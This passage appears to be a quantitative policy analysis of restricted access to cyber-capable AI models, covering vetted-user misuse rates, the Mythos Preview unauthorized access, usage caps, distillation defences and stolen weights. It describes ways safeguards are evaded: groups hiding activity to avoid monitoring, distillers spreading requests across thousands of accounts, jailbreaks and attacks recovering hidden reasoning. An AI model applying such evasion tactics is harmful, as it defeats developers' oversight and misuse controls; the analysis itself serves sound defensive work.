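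### How often vetted people misuse their position

No AI company appears to have published a rate of misuse by approved users. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an early form of trusted access, in which staff manually vetted customers who needed an exemption from the filters on weapons-related science. They assessed each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and security. The company considered it unlikely that an attacker would exploit these exemptions, but gave no number.

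An analyst therefore has to borrow a rate from other vetted professions, and those rates vary widely. Police forces in England and Wales dismissed 593 officers in the year to March 2024, according to the College of Policing, which is about 0.4% of all officers. That rate is probably too high for this purpose, because forces dismiss officers for many things besides abusing their access. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, Herbig (2017) counted 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. Roughly four million people hold US security clearances, so even if all the offenders had held one, the rate would be under one in a million a year. That rate is too low, because it covers one rare crime and only the people whom the authorities identified.

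Among 5,000 approved users, the police rate implies 20 misusers a year, and the espionage rate implies about one every 260 years. The 0.05% in the example lies between these rates, but no evidence narrows the range further.

A US prosecution involved people much more like those AI companies approve. In December 2025, the Department of Justice announced that two cybersecurity professionals had pleaded guilty to extorting American companies with the ALPHV BlackCat ransomware in 2023. One had managed incident response, helping companies recover from attacks, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. With a third man from the same industry, they gave the gang's administrators 20% of the proceeds for the use of its ransomware and extortion platform. One victim paid them about $1.2 million.

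Both men could plausibly have qualified for an approved tier, since they were employed by real firms. The case doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many other responders did the same. If 20,000 people worked in such jobs and these three were the only offenders that year, the rate would be 0.015%, but 20,000 is a guess and there may have been more offenders. The case also shows why $h$ should count only extra harm. These men bought working ransomware from a criminal service, so looser AI filters might have added little to the harm they did.

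Detection can also take a long time. The crimes dated from 2023, and the charges came in late 2025. If a company reviews its approved users after six months and finds no criminals, it has learned little about offences that take two years to surface.

### The Mythos Preview incident

Project Glasswing had an access failure on its first day. A small group in a private online forum reportedly began using Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Bloomberg published the story on 21 April, after seeing screenshots and a live demonstration. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group reportedly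 still had access on 23 April.

The group used the model regularly but not for hacking, reportedly to avoid detection. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* says the group reportedly used it for "building simple websites." A member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. VKTR noted that the company had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off the access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive capabilities.

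The person whose access the group used did not work for any of the partners Anthropic had selected for Glasswing. An estimate of approved people should therefore include contractors, testers and the developer's own staff, and it should allow for slow detection. Anthropic's wording suggests, but does not prove, that the company learned of the group from journalists. The group spent two weeks building websites, so monitoring for dangerous requests would have found nothing, but monitoring for unfamiliar devices or locations might have detected the group.

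The leak also appears to have done no harm, which matters for $h$. If nine leaks in ten go to harmless hobbyists and one goes to a criminal who would cause $20 million of extra harm, the average is $2 million per leak. Using the criminal's figure for every leak would overstate the risk tenfold.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies and that a leak "was bound to happen". The arithmetic supports this. If each person independently has a 0.1% chance a year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 63% with 1,000 people and more than 99% with 5,000. A programme of that size should plan for leaks and estimate their number and the harm each does. Lindner also concluded that China must already have obtained the model. An intelligence service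 could certainly recruit a contractor, but another group's success in getting access is not evidence that China tried.

### When nobody has seen any misuse

A company may have an approved tier with a clean record and want to know how much that proves. The "three divided by $n$" rule for identity checks that no tester has beaten also works for people over time, with one change for the cases that the company misses. Let $E$ be the exposure, meaning the number of approved people multiplied by the years they have had access, and $d$ the share of misuse cases that the company would detect. On average the company detects $mEd$ cases, so the upper limit on $m$ is:

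$$m_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{E \times d}$$

If a company approves 5,000 people, would catch every case of misuse, and finds none in a year, the upper limit on the share who misuse the model is 0.06%. If it would catch only one case in five, the limit is 0.3%, or 15 people a year. If nobody knows whether it would catch any cases, finding none sets no limit.

It also takes time to accumulate enough use for a helpful estimate. Anthropic's three-tier programme opened on 6 October 2026, so 5,000 users would have accumulated only about 820 person-years by 5 December. If no misuse had been found by then, the upper limit on the annual misuse rate would be 0.37% with perfect detection, or 1.8% if the company catches one case in five. Both limits are too high to be useful, and 1.8% is more than four times the dismissal rate for police.

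For outsiders who get in through an organisation, the number of organisations is a better measure of exposure than the number of people. About 50 partners had access to Mythos from April, and Anthropic announced roughly 150 more on 2 June. If all 150 started that day and every partner kept access until the programmes merged in October, the total is about 77 partner-years. If there were no incidents at partners, and Anthropic would have detected any that occurred, the upper limit for $c$ is 3.9% a year. If the April leak is counted as a partner incident, although it came through a vendor, the rate is 1.3% a year, with a 95% interval from 0.03% to about 7%. The 1% in the earlier example is consistent with this record, but so are rates several times higher.

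The company can measure $d$ by staging misuse. Without warning the monitoring team, consenting staff at approved organisations could ask the model to help attack systems that Anthropic or OpenAI has built for the purpose. If the monitors flag 12 of 40 such attempts, the detection rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 47%. The cautious choice is 17%, which puts the limit for 5,000 people over a year at about 0.35%. In some of the attempts, the staff should behave as the April group did and avoid anything suspicious.

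### What approved defenders have found and fixed

The benefits of Project Glasswing are easier to count than its risks, at least at the first stage. In its May update, Anthropic said it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in important software. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the web's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

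The total had grown to at least 129,000 verified flaws by the end of July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws are rated high or critical. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher, because the partners' figures come from a survey. The survey covers 33 reports, and organisations sorted their findings in different ways. There are about 200 partners, so assuming that the others found as much as those that answered gives a factor of roughly five or six. Partners that found a lot may have been more willing to answer, so the true factor could be much smaller.

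Far fewer flaws have been fixed. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches so far, about 7% of the total if each patch fixes one flaw. Anthropic tracks the open-source scans on a public dashboard. According to the dashboard's first figures, quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects by 22 May, and the projects had patched 97 of them.

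VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) follows the same record to 2 November, when it held 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, calls the result "a staggering failure". Comparing fixes with all findings is too harsh, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of them to anyone who could fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that the public ledger listed 7,349 findings, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Software maintainers had received 5,083 of the remaining 5,276 and fixed 217, or about 4%. That rate is still low, and maintainers fixed only 15 more flaws between early September and early November.

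| What the figure covers | Flaws | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans: serious flaws reported by 22 May | 530 | 75 (14%) |
| The same scans: flaws of any severity reported by 22 May | 1,596 | 97 (6%) |
| The same scans: flaws in the public ledger reported by 2 November | 5,083 | 217 (4%) |
| Partners' findings April to July, plus Anthropic's to October | About 134,500 | Over 9,300 patches (about 7%) |

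In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. The 90 days for the May reports had ended by late August, so the first reason explains less of the November figure. The overload has continued. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and by October the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws.

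When reports are sent without review, maintainers have to review them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six were of low severity. Anthropic says that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are real. Both figures may be right, since curl is a single, heavily examined project and its reports came through a scanner that leaves the reviewing to maintainers. An estimate of benefits should apply the 94.2% only to reviewed findings.

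Organisations that own the code they scan seem to fix flaws much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its code-scanning product, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says patching was slower in its open-source work because those fixes often depend on volunteers, whereas these companies were repairing their own code. A developer choosing between two applicants should therefore ask who will write and install the fixes as well as who will find the flaws.

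### From findings to harm prevented

A defender who finds a flaw prevents harm only if someone fixes it, users install the fix, and an attacker would otherwise have exploited the flaw and done damage. The benefit $B$ should also exclude flaws that defenders would have found anyway with a public model.

A rough calculation suggests that the programme's benefit depends heavily on how many of the 33,000 serious flaws get fixed. If the partners and Anthropic have fixed 7%, that is about 2,300 flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public flaw catalogue to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%. If attackers would have exploited the same share of the fixed flaws, the programme has prevented the exploitation of about ten. Anterola and colleagues estimated that trusted access adds $0.32 billion of harm a year, so those ten would have had to cause about $31 million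 of damage each, on average, for the benefit to offset that harm. If defenders fixed all 33,000 flaws, the programme would prevent the exploitation of about 150, and an average of $2.1 million each would be enough.

The 0.45% is the weakest number in this calculation. It rests on only two exploited flaws, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 1.6%. It also describes flaws that defenders had already made public. Attackers with a model like Mythos might exploit far more of them if no fixes existed. Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws among the large US firms in the programme, which suggests that the benefits were not yet visible in attacks. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

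In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details others need to judge. Anthropic's main evidence that Mythos is better comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with the public model Opus 4.6. Extra effort or practice could explain part of that gap. A cleaner test would give two similar teams the same code and the same amount of time, one with the restricted model and one with the best public model, and count the serious flaws that only the first team found.

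Unfixed findings also add risk. A partner with hundreds of known, unrepaired flaws holds a list that would be valuable to a thief, so a break-in there could do more harm than one at a firm with no access. An estimate of $h$ for an active partner should include this risk, which grows when flaws are found faster than they are fixed.

### The case for giving defenders a head start

Supporters of differential access, the policy of giving defenders early access to a model, assume that a restriction will not keep a capability from attackers for good. Attackers may use open models that trail the best ones or steal a restricted model, and some states may build their own. If a developer withholds a model from everybody until attackers have the capability, defenders will face the new attacks without having used the model to prepare. Supporters therefore argue that the developer should give defenders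 access first, starting with those who protect many others and can keep the model secure.

The argument justifies early access only for people who use the time to make repairs. A year's head start in finding flaws helps defenders little if the fixes take two years, and may even help attackers if the list of flaws leaks. The evidence from Glasswing supports the part of the argument about finding flaws much more strongly than the part about fixing them. Anthropic's later measures are consistent with that reading. In August it announced $35 million in model credits for organisations that patch open-source software, and in October it launched a programme that provides operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks with on-site engineers as well as models.

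Choosing the wrong defenders also wastes the head start. Tech Brew, citing Axios, reports that CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, had no access to Mythos in the first weeks, although the National Security Agency was already using it. Leaving out an organisation that warns thousands of others loses far more protection than leaving out a typical company.

Delays and mistaken refusals reduce the benefit, and a company can count them. Red Team reviews have been taking longer than Anthropic's two-week target, and Anthropic sets no target for Specialized Access. Customers of its cloud partners get Mythos about five business days after approval. If an organisation's work prevents $200,000 of harm a year, each month of waiting costs about $17,000. Anthropic reduces this cost by giving applicants a lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their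 application.

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an earlier version of the programme's rules, said the company expected to mistakenly decline some eligible applicants and block some approved users' legitimate work. The current rules still warn approved users of wrongful blocks. Neither document gives an error rate, so the company should measure it. A second team can review a random sample of declined applications, and approved users can report blocks so that reviewers can judge whether each request was within the user's tier. If filters wrongly stop 20% of a defender's work, a first estimate is that $B$ falls by 20%, though it may fall further if the rest of the work depends on the blocked step.

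A stricter review has to prevent enough misuse to make up for the legitimate organisations it wrongly excludes. Suppose a new rule excludes 50 such organisations, each of which would have prevented $200,000 of harm and added $95,000 of risk a year. Excluding them causes a net loss of $5.25 million a year. At $2 million per case of misuse, the rule has to stop about three cases a year among other applicants to be worthwhile.

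### How wide a tier should be

Each extra organisation tends to add less protection as a programme grows. A company that maintains an operating system protects everyone who uses it, while a typical retailer protects only itself. Each extra organisation probably also adds more risk, because firms that join later often have weaker security. A tier is at its best size when admitting the next organisation would add as much harm as it prevents.

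The table applies this to three invented groups. Every organisation has 25 approved users, each with a 0.05% yearly chance of misuse. The yearly chance that an outsider gets in is 0.5% for makers of widely used software, 2% for infrastructure operators and 3% for ordinary firms. One case costs $2 million under Red Team Access and about $235,000 under Defense Access, and these costs are proportional to the model's success rates in Anthropic's test.

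| Group | Organisations | Harm added by each, Red Team Access | Harm added by each, Defense Access | Harm prevented by each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of widely used software | 50 | $35,000 | $4,100 | $1,000,000 |
| Infrastructure operators | 500 | $65,000 | $7,600 | $100,000 |
| Ordinary firms | 10,000 | $85,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

If only the first two groups get Red Team Access, the programme prevents about $66 million more harm than it causes each year. Admitting the ordinary firms to the same tier turns that into a net loss of about $584 million. Giving them Defense Access instead adds a net benefit of $100 million, provided they can do most of their useful work under the tighter filters.

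The same reasoning applies within an organisation. An infrastructure operator that moves from Defense to Red Team Access adds about $57,000 of expected harm a year, so the move is worthwhile only if attacking its own systems prevents at least that much harm beyond what its defensive work already prevents. Anthropic's rules similarly direct most infrastructure operators to Defense Access and advise companies with several tiers to give each team only the one it needs.

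The result depends heavily on the assumed harm per case. If misuse under Defense Access cost $1 million instead of $235,000, each ordinary firm would add $42,500 of harm and prevent $20,000, so the wide tier would cause more harm than it prevents. The benchmark behind the ratio between the tiers did not measure help with single steps, so a company considering a wide Defense tier should test that separately.

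A developer can also extend a model's benefits to more people without giving them direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer the model, and that the risk is much lower when they receive only a specific output, such as a proposed patch or a security alert. Since August, Claude Security has used Mythos to scan customers' code and return findings, without letting customers prompt the model. Under the Cyber Verification Program, approved security firms can also apply to serve clients who receive only finished work reviewed by the firms' staff.

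This arrangement keeps much of $B$ while reducing $h$ for the customer's staff almost to zero. It suits organisations that need protection but would struggle to secure the model, such as small hospitals and water utilities. The risk moves to the intermediary, because an outsider who breaks into a security firm with direct access to Mythos gains that access and perhaps details of every client's unfixed flaws. The firm's $c$ and $h$ therefore need a separate, more cautious estimate. Output that looks harmless can also help attackers, because a detailed description of a flaw is useful to anyone who can find the same code unpatched elsewhere.

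### Seat caps, monitoring and retention

Anthropic limits the number of seats in its two upper tiers, and only people on the team named in the application can fill them. The limits reduce the part of the risk that grows with staff numbers. In the example at the start of this section, cutting the seats from 75 (the Red Team limit) to 25 (the Specialized limit) reduces the added harm from $95,000 to $45,000 a year. Further cuts would not reduce the $20,000 that comes from outsiders, unless having fewer accounts also made a break-in harder.

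A low cap may reduce protection only slightly. The consulting firm Booz Allen says one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, with 138 code repositories, in 12 days, according to unwire.hk. Reviews of that size had previously taken a larger team several months. If one analyst can do that much, the work is probably limited by the number of staff who can check and repair what the model finds, and most of them do not need the model's looser filters.

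Monitoring and data retention leave the number of people with access the same, but they can deter misuse, shorten it and raise the detection rate $d$. Retained records also let investigators review past conversations when they learn of a new kind of misuse. According to its 2025 report, Anthropic also paid intelligence firms to watch for leaked keys, especially markets in keys belonging to organisations with exemptions from its filters. This can reveal thefts that the keys' owners haven't noticed.

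Some organisations in the Cyber Verification Program are exempt from data retention, so a single detection rate for the programme would hide a large difference between exempt and monitored users. Suppose the company has a 40% chance of catching misuse in 4,000 person-years of use with retention, and a 5% chance in 1,000 person-years without it. If it has seen no misuse in either group, the upper limit on the misuse rate is about 0.19% a year for monitored users and 6% for exempt ones. The exempt group, a fifth of the programme, could then contain up to 60 misusers a year, compared with about eight in the monitored group.

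## API-only release and usage caps

Keeping a model's weights on its own servers lets a developer act against misuse after release, which is almost impossible once the weights are published. The benefit of API-only release therefore equals the harm the developer can still stop after it learns of a problem.

### What a developer can do after release

Logs help investigators only for as long as the company keeps them. Anthropic keeps most Fable customers' data for 30 days. It says this rule has real downsides with customers but helps it study and stop attempts to get past the filters. If someone misuses the model for 90 days before being noticed, about two thirds of the record will be gone, unless the company had already set some of it aside.

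The developer can also change the rules for a model that people are already using. Distillers want the written reasoning that Claude produces before it answers, so Anthropic has tightened its API to protect that reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the stricter rules for models such as Opus 5.5 cover only API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because new accounts showed the most distillation abuse. The rules cover every API account for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Some honest customers had to adapt their software.

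Filters can also be loosened. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust.

Bans and filters can't take back answers that a model has already given. Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but by then MiniMax had collected millions of answers.

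### The harm that can still be stopped

Let $h$ be the monthly harm from people misusing the model, and $T$ the number of months until they could get equally good help elsewhere. Let $d$ be the months that pass before the company notices the misuse and acts, and $b$ the share of the remaining harm that its action prevents. The harm stopped is:

$$W = b \times h \times (T - d)$$

If $d$ is longer than $T$, the developer acts too late and $W$ is zero. For published weights, $b$ is close to zero no matter how quickly the developer notices.

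Suppose misuse causes $2 million of harm a month, equivalent help will be available elsewhere in 12 months, and bans stop half of the misusers for good. A company that bans them after three months prevents $9 million of harm, while one that takes nine months prevents $3 million.

Using the average time to notice can make API-only release look worthless when it isn't. Suppose the company has the same chance of noticing each month, and takes 12 months on average. Putting 12 into the formula gives zero. But it notices some cases in the first weeks, and the average time left is:

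$$T - \mu\left(1 - \exp(-T/\mu)\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average time to notice. With both $T$ and $\mu$ at 12 months, this comes to 4.4 months, so the company still prevents about $4.4 million, even though it misses 37% of cases entirely within the year.

Known detection times range from hours to weeks. Anthropic has often banned distillation accounts within two hours of a campaign starting, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The forum group that got into Mythos Preview had access for at least two weeks. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, the earliest activity dates from the first week of July, so OpenAI may have taken up to 13 weeks to detect it. These cases were all eventually detected, so they are too optimistic a guide to the rest. Distillation is also unusually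 easy to detect, because thousands of accounts send similar requests.

### When approved recipients held the weights

A company can vet the people who receive a model's weights and still lose control of the copies. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but copies kept circulating, and by mid-March hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

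In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Within days, Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. The copy carried a watermark that let Mistral roughly trace the source of the leak, but the company could not undo it.

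Neither leak is known to have caused serious harm, and both models were far weaker than today's. But a single careless or disloyal recipient was enough to cause each leak, and the leaks were permanent. Suppose 200 organisations each have an independent 1% chance of leaking per year. If they hold the weights, there is an 87% chance that the model becomes public within a year. If they can only use the model through the developer's server, the developer can expect two leaks of access a year. If each lasts two weeks, outsiders get about four weeks of use a year.

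### The June 2026 withdrawal

The clearest test of the power to withdraw a model came on 12 June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had unveiled days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

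On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Ordinary users had gone 19 days without it. Mythos 5, the stronger model, returned first, probably because it had few users and Anthropic knew who they were.

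The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. If so, $T$ was zero and the withdrawal prevented almost nothing. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but outside experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

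The cost to legitimate users is hard to measure, but a hypothetical calculation can illustrate it. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 200 million of them each lost five cents a day by falling back on an older model, they lost a total of $190 million over 19 days. The five cents is an invented figure, and a programmer who depended on Fable would have lost far more, while many others would hardly have noticed.

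Some of the disruption continued after the ban ended. When Fable 5 returned, some routine coding and debugging requests went to the older Opus 4.8 instead, according to RANE (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, also advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls for checking the nationality of people who use AI.

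A company can withdraw a model within hours, but it will hesitate if it can only switch the model off for everyone. An analyst should lower $W$ by the chance that the company won't act. Identity records make it possible to withdraw access from only some users, a benefit the pass-through rate leaves out. If Anthropic had verified each user's nationality, it could have obeyed the order and kept serving Americans. Tightening one filter would disrupt service even less.

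### Stolen weights

API-only release offers no protection if someone steals the weights. Anthropic treats this as a separate danger from misuse through its servers, because a thief could use the model without its protections. The company says it has more than 100 security controls for weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these controls, which are designed mainly to stop non-state attackers, leaving theft by a determined state as the largest acknowledged gap. That assessment dates from May 2025, and the models on Anthropic's servers have since become much more attractive targets for theft.

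The harm from stolen weights depends on what the thief does with them. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a Mythos-level model would add $135.8 billion a year in cybercrime harm with open weights and $0.32 billion under trusted access. If the weights had a 1% chance per year of being stolen and published, the expected harm in the following year would be about $1.4 billion, roughly four times the harm under trusted access. At a 0.24% chance, the two would be about equal.

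A state that stole the weights would more likely keep them to itself. In the same model, the two most skilled tiers of attacker add $0.25 billion under an open API and $0.5 billion with open weights, so a 1% chance of such a theft adds at most $5 million. Nobody has published a good estimate of either chance, so an analyst should run the calculation with several values and show how much of the total comes from theft.

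### What a usage cap costs a misuser

A cap matters only to someone who needs more use than one account allows. If a project needs $U$ exchanges, the cap is $c$ exchanges per account per day and each account works for $t$ days, the number of accounts needed is:

$$k = \frac{U}{c \times t}$$

rounded up. Here $t$ is the length of the project or the working life of an account, whichever is shorter. At a price $P$ per account, the accounts cost $k \times P$. If each account has a chance $x$ of leading the company to the whole operation, the chance that the company finds it is:

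$$1 - (1 - x)^k$$

Suppose a fraud gang wants a million personalised messages written in 90 days. If each account is capped at 100 exchanges a day, the gang needs 112 accounts, which cost $33,600 at $300 each. If each account has a 1% chance of exposing the gang, the AI company has a 68% chance of finding it. Halving the cap raises the number of accounts to 223, the cost to $66,900 and the chance of discovery to 89%.

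If the gang makes $2 million when it succeeds and nothing when it is discovered, the cap cuts its expected profit from about $615,000 to $146,000. Only $33,300 of that drop is the cost of extra accounts. The rest comes from the greater risk of discovery, so a cap works mainly by making the gang expose itself more often.

This depends on the company linking the accounts to each other. If it bans each one separately, a gang with 112 accounts loses about one and buys a replacement for $300.

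The known distillation campaigns show that a usage cap does little when accounts are cheap. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, and Alibaba's spring campaign about 1,150, or 26 a day. Moonshot averaged more than 3,400 because it sent its 3.4 million exchanges through only hundreds of accounts, but most accounts made relatively few. If all 25,000 of Alibaba's accounts had lasted the full 45 days, a cap of 100 exchanges per account per day would have allowed 112 million, almost four times what Alibaba used.

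If an account costs $30 and handles 1,150 exchanges, it adds under three cents to the cost of each. An answer of about 1,500 words (some 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that AI companies bill for) costs eight cents at Fable 5.2's list price. A distiller in that position can spread its requests across many accounts, and a lower cap only makes it use more of them. Either these companies could buy accounts easily, or Anthropic was banning the accounts early and the companies could afford to replace them. Both explanations suggest that the supply of accounts wasn't holding the companies back.

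Caps start to limit misuse when accounts are expensive or short-lived. If Anthropic had banned every account within its first day, a cap of 100 would have forced Alibaba to find 288,000 accounts. These would have cost $8.6 million at $30 each, or $86 million at $300 each. An identity check has the same effect by raising the price of each new account, provided the cap applies to the verified person rather than to each account they open.

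### Harms that need volume and harms that need a few answers

The table applies the formula to projects of very different sizes. The 16 million exchanges are the total for the campaigns Anthropic described in February, and the other volumes are illustrative.

| Project, spread over 90 days | Exchanges needed | Accounts at 100 a day | Accounts at 10 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting one detailed plan | 480 | 1 | 1 |
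| Coaching a novice through a long project | 2,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Writing messages for a mass fraud | 1,000,000 | 112 | 1,112 |
| Distilling a model | 16,000,000 | 1,778 | 17,778 |

In one trial, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with Claude as well. Someone who sent a message every two minutes through two eight-hour days would send 480 messages. A cap of ten messages a day would stretch that to 48 days, but it would also make the model nearly useless for legitimate work.

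Caps on total use are least effective against biological misuse. Anthropic worries most about techniques that draw out detailed answers to most of the questions in a dangerous field, and even those take only hundreds or thousands of exchanges. Mass fraud and distillation require much heavier use, so caps can hinder them more. Cyberattacks fall in between, because advice on a single step takes a handful of messages, while a model that carries out an attack by itself may make thousands of requests. For cyberattacks, capping tokens works better than capping messages.

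A developer can make usage caps restrict small projects by counting only the requests that its filters mark as borderline. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and the filters mark half of those requests. With a limit of five marked requests per account, the novice would need six accounts, whereas a general cap of 100 requests a day would not affect them. Honest biologists would hit the same limit, so the developer would need a separate tier for approved users.

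### Anthropic's figure of 90% to 99%

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that new defences had cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract from Claude by around 90% to 99% (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) calls the evidence for this early.

The figure can't be credited to caps because Anthropic uses them together with other defences. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company limits how reasoning data moves between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction, and penalises persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and bills for blocked requests. The classifier mistakenly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate use, or fewer than 1,000 of every million legitimate requests if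 Anthropic counts per request. The company also turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. At Fable 5.2's list prices, each trillion would have brought in between $8 million and $40 million.

The range is wide, because a 90% cut lets through ten times as much as a 99% cut. Anthropic had counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba from May to July. If the cut applied evenly to exchanges, a 90% cut would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as in the three February campaigns combined, and a 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million.

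Anthropic can also count only the distillation it detects. Suppose distillers took 100 units of data before the change and Anthropic detected all of it. If they now take 20 units and Anthropic detects five, it will report a 95% fall when the true fall is 80%. Test purchases from resellers would show how large this error is.

Some capabilities improve a lot with only a little distilled data, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so reducing the data doesn't reduce capability by the same proportion. OpenAI tested the value of hidden reasoning by training two copies of one model, the first on another model's exact reasoning and the second on the summaries that users can see. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After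 further training, it did better only at the largest amount of computing tested and worse at smaller amounts. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit how much hacking skill a copy acquires.

The distillers may also have switched to other companies' models. Unnamed sources told The Information that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though no public records confirm this. If they did switch, Anthropic's figure of 90% to 99% overstates the reduction across the industry.

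OpenAI measured its defences by attacking them. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers that adapted to the defences tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rate of a second kind of attack, on the request in progress, fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These rates are per attempt, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's total, and they don't depend on catching real distillers.

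A success rate like this can be used directly in the cap formula, because failed attempts also count toward the cap. A distiller who wants a million pieces of reasoning in 90 days, under a cap of 100 attempts a day per account, needs 206 accounts if 54% of attempts succeed and 55,556 if 0.2% do. At $300 an account, the cost rises from about $62,000 to $16.7 million. But the 0.2% is an average over six attacking models, and a real distiller would keep whichever method worked best. If that method succeeded 2% of the time, 5,556 accounts would be enough, far fewer than the 25,000 that Alibaba used.

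## How long a restriction stays useful as other models catch up

An access restriction prevents harm only while the people it keeps out have no equally good substitute. Once a would-be attacker can download a model that writes exploits as well as Mythos does, access to Mythos would not improve their chance of success. Anthropic's refusal to let them use it then no longer prevents harm, however strict its identity checks are.

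The yearly figures in the earlier calculations assume that the best alternative stays the same for twelve months. In reality rivals release stronger models, some developers publish weights, and distillation can copy part of a model's ability. To correct for this, an analyst chooses the capability that the misuse depends on and estimates the number of months $T$ until a substitute offers it without comparable restrictions. The analyst then multiplies the yearly protective value by the share of the year before that date:

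$$V_{\text{adjusted}} = V_{\text{year}} \times \frac{\min(T, 12)}{12}$$

A restriction that would prevent $60 million of harm over a year, spread evenly, prevents $25 million if a full substitute for the restricted model becomes available after five months.

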